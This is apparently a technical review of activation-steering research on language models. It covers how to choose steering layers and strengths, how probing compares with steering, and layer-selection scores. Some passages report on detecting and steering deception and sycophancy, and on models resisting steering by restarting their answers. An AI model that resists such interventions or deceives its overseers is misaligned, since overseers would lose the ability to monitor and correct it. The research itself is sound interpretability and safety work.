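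The S-shaped curve held in most cases, but some exceptions came from how the researchers measured the concept. They asked another language model whether the steered text contained any word linked to it. When they steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the score rose, dipped and rose again, because the judging model at first counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad".

### The push needed at a late layer

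Instead of fixing a strength in advance, one can calculate it from a probe. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, do this separately for each layer and prompt. If a probe gives the state a score g, the push that moves the score to a target g₀ is

a = (g₀ − g) / ‖w‖

where w is the probe's direction and the edit adds *a* times w scaled to length 1. Their target was a probability of 99.99% that the concept is present, which is a score of about 9.2. A state with a score of −2 and a probe with ‖w‖ = 0.5 would need a push of about 22.

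A late layer usually needs a longer vector, even if it is no harder to steer. If all hidden states at a later layer are five times as long but otherwise arranged in the same way, the matching probe has weights one fifth the size, and the formula gives a push five times as long. That push is the same size relative to the hidden states. A late layer is harder to steer only if the two groups are closer together relative to the length of the states.

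Across four concepts, each steered in both directions, the median length of the push ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the longest push was 249. Gao and colleagues attribute the extreme values to a few "hard" layers. The figures combine layers whose states differ in length, so a push of 249 isn't necessarily large relative to that layer's state.

The pushes reached the target in every case because the formula solves for a push that does so. This shows that one can move a probe's score at will at any layer where the probe works, but not that the model then behaves differently. In a separate test with 300 film-related outputs, Gao and colleagues found that their vectors controlled sentiment better than a rival method's, but this is evidence about the vectors rather than the layers.

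### The best layer differs between inputs

A sweep usually selects one layer for each behaviour, but that layer may not suit every prompt. For example, a layer might turn a number x into 3x if x is positive and into 0 otherwise. Steering could add 1 either before or after this layer.

| Input | Output without a push | Push before the layer | Push after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
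| x = −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the first input, pushing early works better because the layer triples the push. For the second, an early push has no effect because x stays negative. Gadgil and colleagues prove the general point with a similar miniature model that has four tokens.

They then looked for the effect in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 with 40 layers, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality traits and risky AI behaviour. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-probability of the wanted answer minus that of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the question's "steerability". A slope of 1.26 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 3.5.

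When Gadgil and colleagues picked the best layer for each question separately, the average slope was 55% higher in Llama and 86% higher in Qwen than with the best fixed layer. This layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. But finding it required a full sweep with the wanted answer already known. To choose a layer in practice, they trained a small network to predict it from an embedding of the prompt. They used this network with both the usual CAA vector and a vector that another network predicts for each input.

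| Vector | Layer | Slope, Llama 2 7B | Slope, Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | fixed | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| CAA | predicted | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| predicted | fixed | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| predicted | predicted | 2.36 | 2.07 |

Predicting the layer raised the CAA slope by 19% in Llama, about a third of the possible gain, and by 12% in Qwen, about a seventh. Predicting the vector at a fixed layer helped more, so it is probably the better choice if there is only time for one.

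Steering also backfires on some questions, which the average slope doesn't show. With CAA at the best fixed layer, about a quarter of the questions in Llama had a slope of zero or below, and predicting the layer cut this to 15%. When the prompts included added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, fixed-layer steering sometimes pushed the wrong way even on average, as with narcissism in Qwen. Steering at the predicted layers corrected these cases, and it also helped in the more recent 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

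Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, put the same question in terms of probabilities. They tested six personality traits with yes/no questions in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, and steered up to five layers at once. In this comparison, they chose both the fixed layers and the separate layers for each input with knowledge of the wanted answer. Averaged over the six traits, the probability of that answer in Llama was:

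| Number of layers steered | Same layers for every input | Separate layers for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |

With one layer, a good fixed choice gives most of the benefit. The difference becomes large only with two or three layers, where the fixed set starts to do harm. This is compatible with the gains of 55% and 86%, which are gains in slope, because a slope can keep growing when the probability is already close to 100%. For example, if the difference in log-probability rises from 4 to 6, it grows by half, but the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

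Some of the benefit of choosing layers comes from choosing the steering strength. Nelwan and Wicaksono also searched all 4,960 sets of three layers for each input. On inputs where the answer had room to change, a third of the best sets in Llama and 61% in Aya included one of the first three layers, where steering had almost no effect. Each set had to contain three layers, so when two were enough, the search filled the third place with a layer that had no effect. In Llama, a third layer from the middle of the model added about 8 points when the search chose one, while a filler layer added 0.02.

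A predictor that uses only the prompt achieved an average of 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. The Aya figure is uncertain because each trait had only 8 to 32 test questions on which the result could change.

### One push or several

Another problem with the single-layer rule is that the effect of the push may fade before the output. In *Stories in Space*, the effect faded when the researchers used probe weights to push Llama 3.1 8B towards happiness at one layer. They attribute this to self-repair. When they pushed at layers 7 to 14 instead, using each layer's own probe weights, the effect lasted to the output.

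Two other explanations are possible. First, eight pushes add up to a much larger edit than one, so a fair control would be a single push of eight times the strength. Second, the researchers measured the effect with a separate probe at each layer. An edit along layer 8's probe direction could stay in the stream while the probe at layer 12, which reads a different direction, no longer detected it. In that case nothing would have corrected the edit, although it would still be useless for steering.

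The choice of vector mattered as much as the number of layers. With the difference of averages, steering at a single layer was enough to change the model's ratings of a story. It also had less effect on concepts the researchers weren't targeting, though its largest effect on the target was smaller. The effect of steering at one layer therefore doesn't always fade. In these experiments, it faded only with probe weights.

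Steering more layers also brings diminishing returns. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the layers with any real effect lie in a narrow band in the middle, and that their vectors point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, and it reached 0.92 for neighbouring layers. Steering a second layer therefore mostly repeats the effect of steering the first. This is also why testing each layer alone and taking the top three works almost as well as the exhaustive search.

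Gadgil and colleagues also tried steering at their two or three top-ranked layers. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with CAA vectors, but one layer remained better with vectors predicted for each input. On longer answers, two or three layers generally worked better than one. Any sweep should therefore vary both the number of layers and the strength per layer. Adding the same vector at three layers instead of one roughly triples the total push, so unless a comparison accounts for this, an effect of the extra strength will be attributed to the extra layers.

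### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering that affects the output may still not control the whole answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many features, each with its own direction. They added the direction at every token the model wrote, at a strength where first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

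In one case, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it was explaining probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt scored 75 against 0 for the first, even though it included Snell's law from optics. The model announced a restart like this in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the final attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

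The larger model's greater resistance to steering may not be due to size alone, because the models were also steered at different depths. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 of 80, a relative depth of 0.41, and the smaller ones at depths between 0.48 and 0.62. They acknowledge that they picked layer 33 after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries, even though the autoencoder came from layer 50. They suspect that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct it. If so, the difference between the models may partly reflect depth, and the 3.8% figure comes from a layer that favoured recovery. Steering all five models at several matched depths would separate the effect of size from that of depth.

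Most of the recovery seems to come from the model rereading its own text rather than detecting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the openings of derailed answers. The copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts succeeded. Steering therefore makes recovery harder and doesn't specially trigger it.

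What happens after a restart is less clear. The researchers scored how well the steered model stayed on topic from three starting points. It scored 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

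An instruction can also weaken steering. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of answers in which it restarted from 7.4% to 31.7%. Unlike fading, which happens between layers at a single token position, this recovery happens between sentences, so a sweep that scores only the first token of each answer cannot detect it.

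### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Most steering sweeps use multiple-choice questions because they are quick to score, but this scoring can make a layer look better than it is. Nelwan and Wicaksono, for example, compare only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If steering left the model with a 0.9% chance of writing "yes", a 0.1% chance of writing "no" and a 99% chance of writing nonsense, "yes" would still score 90%.

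To guard against this, they also had the steered models explain their answers in up to 200 tokens, and measured the perplexity of the explanations with GPT-2 Medium. They counted a collapse whenever steering raised the perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 collapses, 915 came from Llama 3 steered on the desire to create allies, with a full-strength vector at each layer. Of these, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. No other combination of model, trait and strength had more than 17 collapses. Fluency thus depended on both the total steering strength across layers and the trait, and tests of only the other five traits would have made steering five layers seem safe.

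To remedy this, Nelwan and Wicaksono stopped early. They added layers one at a time for each input, checking after each step whether the answer was still improving and whether "yes" and "no" still had a reasonable share of the probability. This used 2.6 layers on average in Llama and cut the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6, with almost no loss of effect.

Steering at one layer and moderate strength seems to do little visible damage. Gadgil and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate the fluency, repetition and coherence of steered answers from 1 to 5, and the averages were all above 4.5 and close to those of unsteered answers. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA changed MMLU scores little. Any damage may instead show up in related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. The size of such side effects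 could partly be predicted from how similarly the model rated the concepts before steering.

Little of this evidence compares side effects between depths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss at early, middle and late layers and found much the same U-shape, so steering has side effects at every depth. But comparing layers on a common scale of *a* can't show which one has the smallest side effects for a given change in behaviour.

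Longer answers are also harder to steer than a choice between two letters. Gadgil and colleagues tested them on questions about truthfulness and safety by comparing the total log-probability of a good response with that of a bad one. Steering moved the comparison in the right direction for 44 to 71% of questions, depending on the model and method, compared with 75 to 92% for multiple choice. In Llama 2 with CAA at the best fixed layer, the average slope for safety was −0.05, so steering had practically no effect. Predicting the layer raised the slope to 0.86, but the comparison still moved in the right direction for only 56% of questions.

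Even these longer comparisons score responses by their probability, which can change without changing what the model writes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering can multiply the probability of a concept's tokens while leaving them too unlikely to appear in sampled text. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, its log-probability rises by 2.3, but a reader of a hundred-word answer probably wouldn't see the word.

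## Whether the best layer to read is the best layer to steer

In a steering sweep, the model has to write new answers for every layer and strength, and someone has to score them. A probing sweep needs only one pass over the examples, so many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. This works only if the two sweeps peak at about the same layer, and checking this requires running both on the same model.

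### Locating a fact and editing it

An older version of this question comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. They often look for the place to edit by causal tracing. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Lionel Messi", so that the model loses the right answer. Then they restore the original hidden state at one position and layer, and measure how much of the answer's probability P returns:

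recovery = (P restored − P noisy) / (P original − P noisy)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.4 after restoring one state, the recovery is 50%.

Tracing is a stronger test than probing because it shows that the model uses a state, not just that a classifier can read it. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. This is less surprising given that layers read from and write to a shared residual stream. If layer 6 writes Messi's old team into the stream, an edit to layer 9 can still overwrite it before later layers use it.

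Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison in diffusion language models that fill in a row of blanks. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared editing success with the tracing effect in the same layers. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, the layers ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In the 7-billion-parameter Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow this pattern.

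Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so errors in tracing probably don't explain the mismatch in Dream. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by measuring editing success directly. Even at well-chosen layers, edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the standard method prepares an edit only for the state when the whole answer is still blank.

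### Emotions in three models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* directly compares probing with steering in three models that accept text, sound and images. The researchers collected 375 examples of five emotions. They steered one layer at a time while the model wrote, adding a vector 0.12 times as long as the hidden state, and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the text. Layers are numbered from 0 here, so layer 27 is the last in Qwen.

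| Model | Layers | Best probing layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

They had decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if their curves correlated below 0.30 or their peaks lay at least five layers apart. In every model, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the curves correlated at 0.30 or higher. Layers that are easier to read therefore tend to be somewhat easier to steer in these models.

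The gap between Qwen's best probing and steering layers may also be smaller than it looks. The probing score, which is the accuracy on text of probes trained on sounds or images, rises until the last layer, but it reaches 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best steering layer. Since the maximum is about 0.56, the score rises by at most about 0.03 after layer 20, while a score from 125 texts has a standard error of about 0.04. Differences between layers are less noisy than that because all layers are tested on the same texts, but the probing peak could easily lie several layers earlier.

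The researchers call the steering band of 0.48 to 0.74 an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to support that claim. Three depths drawn at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six, and would spread out as widely as the probing peaks about one time in five. Qwen's peak also moves from layer 20 to layer 18 when the steering strength is reduced by a third. MiniCPM's peak is the most doubtful, because steering that model towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect (+0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122), so chance may decide which layer comes out best.

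### The 26-fold figure

The paper's most prominent number is that steering in the right zone works about 26 times as well as steering at the best probing layer. It comes from these tests on Qwen, with the change in the probability of joy as the measure:

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random push of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
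| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, which compares steering four layers with steering one. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for a factor of about 7, and steering three more layers accounts for a factor of about 3.6. Steering four late layers together would have been a fairer comparison.

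The ratio is also unstable because its denominator, the effect at layer 27, is close to zero. If the true effect there were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about 4. Subtracting the effect of the random pushes before dividing gives a ratio of more than 300. The interval for steering layer 18 alone also includes zero, so this table doesn't firmly show that steering a single middle layer works.

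A larger sweep in the same paper, with 100 answers per layer for each emotion and strength, is better evidence. The effect on joy peaked at +0.194 at layer 18, and steering did almost nothing at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. So late steering was weak in Qwen. But only the final normalisation and the output matrix act on an edit to the output of layer 27. A push of 0.12 turns the state by about 7°, and no later layer can amplify that small change. The last layer would probably be a poor place for a push of this size regardless of where probes read emotion best.

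### Readable already, with enough layers left

To explain why the peaks differ, the researchers turn the idea that a concept must already be readable, with enough layers left to act on the edit, into a formula. With p(l) for the probing score at layer l, and L for the number of the last layer, they write

steering effect at l ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) · max(0, L − l − τ)

θ is the lowest useful probing score and τ the number of remaining layers below which an edit has no effect. Here is an invented model with L = 10, θ = 0.5 and τ = 0:

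| Layer | Probing score | Above θ | Layers left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 4 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00 |

Probing is best at layer 10, but the formula puts the steering peak at layer 6.

The researchers fitted θ and τ to each model separately. The formula then gave the right layer for Qwen and missed by one layer for Phi-4. This is weak support, because each fit used two adjustable numbers to match a single peak. The fitted values also differ widely between the models, since an edit needs more than 14 remaining layers to have any effect in Phi-4 but only one in Qwen.

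The account doesn't fit MiniCPM, because its probing score peaks at layer 10 and both factors are smaller at every later layer, so no choice of θ and τ can put the steering peak at layer 19. The researchers suggest that each model also has a minimum depth below which steering doesn't work. Alternatively, the early layers may hold the emotion in a form that a probe can read but later layers don't use, or MiniCPM's steering peak may just be noise.

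They also used the logit lens to look for the layer where Qwen settles on an emotional word. The word for the target emotion typically enters the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23, after ranking in the tens of thousands at earlier layers. By their account, steering works best shortly before this, when the emotion is stable but the model hasn't settled on a word. They had set a limit of four layers between the steering peak and this point. The peak at layer 19 just meets that limit, but the weaker push peaked at layer 18, which would have failed because the gap is five layers.

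### Detecting at one layer, steering at five

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose separate layers for reading and steering in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers picked a single detection layer by cross-validation, but steered the best window of five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread over several of them.

| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering window |
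|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Recognising high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the behaviours, the steering window ends nine or ten layers before the detection layer. Deception is only weak evidence against this pattern because its probing curve is almost flat. AUROC is at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the tie-breaking rule selected the earlier of the two layers with a perfect score. A slightly different sample could have moved the detection layer well past the steering window.

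These windows lie at roughly 0.2 to 0.5 of the depth, mostly earlier than the band in the emotion study. The way the researchers measured steering may explain this. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. With D for the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect is

(D steered − D unsteered) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D unsteered)

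A value of 1 means steering made the transcript look like one that shows the behaviour. Attention has to carry the edit from the transcript to the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer, so the edit has to be made early enough to leave sufficient layers for this. In the emotion study, by contrast, steering continued on every token the model wrote.

The researchers also didn't choose the windows for their effect on what the model does. When the steered model wrote its own replies, the yes/no measure often disagreed with a judging model's scores for those replies. On unfamiliar conversations, steering towards high stakes with double-strength average differences moved the yes/no measure by 1.34, more than the full gap, but raised the judge's score only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy at normal strength, the yes/no measure moved the wrong way on unfamiliar maths questions,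 while the judge's score rose from about 1 to 9.42 and coherence fell to 4.17. Each judged score averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against people. Still, the layer that best changes a model's assessment of a text may not be the one that best changes its own behaviour.

### A cheap score that finds good layers

None of this means that hidden states can't help in choosing a steering layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a measure called d′ (the discriminability index), which one can compute from the examples already collected for the steering vector. They project every example onto the line between the two group averages and compare the gap with the spread:

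d′ = (gap between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances)

In the toy example of polite and rude replies, the steering vector uses only the first number. That number is 3 or 5 in the polite states and 1 or 3 in the rude ones. The averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, so d′ is 2.

Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B towards five behaviours. A full sweep of 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs for each model and behaviour. They compared it with testing only the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs) or the top three (15 runs), and worked out what share of the best layer's improvement each shortcut recovered. The medians were:

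| Task and source of the steering vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, state at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers, average over the answer's tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Written answers, last token before the answer begins | 80% | 99% |
| Written answers, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The top three layers are therefore a good shortlist in most cases. The shortlist is least reliable when the vector comes from the final token of an answer. Some individual cases also do much worse than the median. For survival instinct in Llama, with averaged tokens, the best layer raised the score from 0.23 to 0.76, but the top three raised it only to 0.50, about half the gain.

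The test may make d′ look better than it is. Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers because earlier studies had found them hard to steer. They also didn't compare d′ with choosing layers at random. If many of the 22 layers steer well, the best of any three will often be close to the best overall.

They tried to use the same projection to check individual answers after steering, expecting answers that showed the behaviour to land on the positive side of the line. In multiple choice, this check was almost perfect for the three behaviours with high d′ but barely better than chance for the other two. It was inconsistent for written answers. A score that helps to pick a layer therefore can't replace reading the answers.

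### Two scores that can disagree

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, did include random choice, and their results are less favourable to separability. They compare their own method, TopoSteer, with an earlier one called LayerNavigator. LayerNavigator adds two terms for each layer:

score = D + C

D is the share of the variation along the steering vector that lies between the groups rather than within them. C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples, so it is high when these differences all point the same way.

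If the groups are the same size and both measures use the same data, D follows from d′:

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

In the toy example, where d′ is 2, D is 0.5. Since D rises whenever d′ does, the two would rank layers identically.

TopoSteer's score does not depend on the separation between groups, except through a rescaling step. The method takes the difference within each pair, treats these differences as points, and measures the length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. Three differences at (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3) give a length of 1 + 2 = 3. Shifting all three points by the same amount does not change the score, and doubling the distances between them doubles it. If individual examples vary more while the group averages stay fixed, TopoSteer's score goes up and D goes down, so the methods can rank two layers in opposite ways.

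Nguyen and colleagues tested all this on six personality traits in five Llama and Qwen models, always at the same multiplier. Averaged over the models, steering at a single layer gave these probabilities for the wanted answer:

| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the wanted answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Random layer | 76.6% |
| D alone | 76.5% |
| LayerNavigator (D + C) | 77.7% |
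| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 79.2% |

D alone did no better than chance, and in three of the five models it did worse. This conflicts with the results for d′. One likely reason is that Hundia and colleagues tried five steering strengths at each layer, while this comparison used one. A layer with well-separated groups may need a different strength from its neighbours.

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of layers, with one tie. Its table shows that this result comes from the directions-only version, which first scales every difference to length 1. The main version won seven and lost seven. This weakens the argument for the method, that other scores don't account for how much the differences vary in length. Nearly all of the directions-only version's advantage with one layer comes from one model, the 3-billion-parameter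 Qwen2.5.

In that model, one case goes against the advice to steer near the middle. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 52%, while the directions-only version chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and reached 85%. But with so few layers left to process it, a fixed vector mostly shifts the scores of "Yes" and "No" by amounts that are similar across questions, so it may have corrected a bias toward one answer rather than made the model more conscientious.

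The format of the questions also affects the score. The answer that shows the trait is "Yes" in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, so the points fall into two clumps of 350. The difference between the two words cancels out of the steering vector but not out of TopoSteer's network. For the trait the researchers show in detail, removing this difference left the top five layers unchanged.

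Choosing layers by testing how well they steer still works better. Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which learns from steering tests, averaged 81.3% over one to three layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. The complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes, compared with 8.4 for TopoSteer.

### A separate question about directions

Sadeghi and Becker held the layer fixed and varied the direction between the best separator and the difference of averages. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral sentences.

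For truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the criterion also counted cases where the best ranges for steering and probing coincided, so some of the 59 may show no gap. The exact best direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

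Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance. The transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set beforehand.

The safety study found a similar split for deception and high stakes. Logistic regression detected them best on unfamiliar data, but the difference of averages moved the yes/no measure most. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, perhaps because the sycophantic and candid replies differ mainly in their final word. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes that word, while a probe that learns which tokens matter can emphasize it.

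Training can also change how well a direction works. *Steering Without Breaking* includes two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, with the same architecture and training data but different training losses. Steering with the difference of averages gave these results over three attributes:

| Model | Confidence that the text shows the attribute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, unsteered | 34% | 46 |
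| MDLM, steered | 70% | 309 |
| SEDD, unsteered | 33% | 48 |
| SEDD, steered | 97% | 73 |

The same steering method ruins the text in one model and works fairly well in the other, so a result about where or how to steer may not hold even in a model of identical design. Probe weights, however, gave higher perplexity than the difference of averages in both models and in the two larger diffusion models.

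With diffusion models, one also has to choose which rounds to steer in, and reading did help with that choice. The researchers tracked when features for each attribute emerged and concentrated the steering in those rounds. In MDLM, this gave almost the same control as constant steering, with a perplexity of 60 instead of 86.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the best probing layer and the best steering layer comes from reading too much into the peak of a nearly flat probing curve. At the depth Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance, AUROC averaged over their concepts was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths in every model. When scores are that close, chance can move the best probing layer a long way while the steering peak stays where it is. A large gap between the two peaks then shows mainly that probing accuracy is a poor way to choose between those layers.

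The measure d′ avoids part of this problem because it keeps growing after accuracy has stopped. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the relation is:

| d′ | AUROC | Accuracy with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 99.9% |

Hundia and colleagues found maximum d′ values of about 5 to 10 for the behaviours that separated well in multiple choice. When d′ is that high, accuracy barely differs between layers, but d′ can still differ. Unlike a trained probe's accuracy, d′ also measures separation along the vector that the researcher will add.

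But d′ doesn't measure what later layers do with an edit. A layer near the output could have the highest d′ and still be too late to steer, and this part of the two-factor account is sensible. These studies also don't agree on one band of layers that is safe to use everywhere. The best layers they report range from about 0.2 of the depth in Llama 3.1 to the last three layers of a small Qwen model, though the studies measure the effect in different ways. All of the models have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

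### Choosing a layer with fewer runs

The evidence supports using hidden states to shortlist layers and steering tests to choose among them. Suppose someone wants to make a 32-layer model less sycophantic.

1. Collect 128 pairs of written answers, one sycophantic and one candid. Average the hidden states over each answer's tokens, then compute the steering vector and d′ at every layer. This needs no steering.
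2. Leave out the last three layers and take the three with the highest d′, skipping direct neighbours because their vectors are nearly the same. Add one earlier layer, since the best steering window can come well before the best reading layer. The shortlist might be layers 8, 14, 18 and 21.
3. Steer away from sycophancy at each of these layers with pushes of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the length of the hidden state. Have the model write answers to 32 prompts each time, and score both behaviour and fluency. Hundia and colleagues rejected any setting unless more than 28 of 32 answers were fluent.
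4. Test the winning layer and strength on 100 new prompts. Compare it with the unsteered model and with three random directions of the same length at the same layer.

The random directions serve as a control, because adding any vector can change a score. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a random vector at four layers lowered the probability of joy by about 0.1. If sycophancy falls from 0.60 to 0.30 with the steering vector but stays between 0.55 and 0.62 with random ones, the drop comes from the steering vector's direction. If the random vectors lower it to 0.35, most of the drop comes from disturbing the model.

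The shortlist takes 4 × 5 = 20 steering runs, compared with 32 × 5 = 160 for a full sweep. With 32 prompts per run, that is 640 answers instead of 5,120. The final test adds 500 answers either way, so the shortlist reduces the total by about 80%, from 5,620 to 1,140.

The shortcut is riskier when d′ is low at every layer or the vector comes from a single final token. It has failed if no layer on the shortlist beats the random directions. Testing every fourth layer at all five strengths then takes at most 40 more runs, which is still much less compute than the full sweep.

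## What control theory says about reading and steering a layered network

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft and chemical plants. Such a system has a state, inputs that change the state, and measurable outputs. A language model fits this description if we treat depth as time. The hidden state is the state, each layer is one time step, a steering vector is an input, and the scores for the next token are the output. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys research connecting the two fields. The main advantage of control theory for choosing a layer is that one can calculate what a small edit should do at each depth instead of only measuring it.

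### Controllability and observability

The concepts of controllability and observability go back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take its state anywhere. It is observable if one can work out its state from its outputs over time. Both come in degrees, which engineers measure with matrices called Gramians. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes these matrices as capturing how easily inputs excite a state and how easily outputs reveal it.

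The relevant property for steering is output controllability, which *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines as the ability to reach any desired output. State controllability is trivial at the edited layer, because adding the right vector can produce any hidden state.

Which hidden states can be reached also depends on whether the input is a prompt or a steering vector. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. This is not very surprising, since there are only countably many prompts and hidden states fill a continuous space. The paper leaves open whether a prompt could produce a state close enough to have the same effect.

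In Kalman's sense, a system's internal state is observable if it can be worked out from the outputs alone. A probe is an extra sensor inside the system, so a probe that reads a concept well doesn't make the concept observable in this sense. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies Kalman's definition and finds that the text alone generally reveals a model's internal states when there is no system prompt (instructions from the provider that the user may not see). With a system prompt, different internal states can produce the same text.

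### How an edit reaches the output

Number the layers from 0 to L − 1, so that layer l turns h(l) into h(l+1). Let A(l) be the layer's Jacobian, its table of shifts per unit of nudge. If we add a small vector u to the output of layer l, the next layer turns this change into A(l+1)·u, the one after that into A(l+2)·A(l+1)·u, and so on. The final normalisation and the output matrix have a joint Jacobian C, so

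change in output ≈ C·A(L−1)···A(l+1)·u

(Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages a product like this over many texts, but without C.)

Since every layer adds to the stream, each A is the identity matrix plus the layer's response, D. With two layers left, the change in the last hidden state is

(I + D₂)(I + D₁)·u = u + D₁u + D₂u + D₂D₁u

The edit persists, each layer responds to it, and the second layer also responds to the first layer's response. Each of these terms follows one of the routes that Veit and colleagues counted, which pass through some layers and skip others. Together, the terms can amplify, rotate or cancel the edit. After 20 layers, a change that grew 10% longer at each layer would be 6.7 times its original length, while one that shrank 10% at each layer would be 12% of it.

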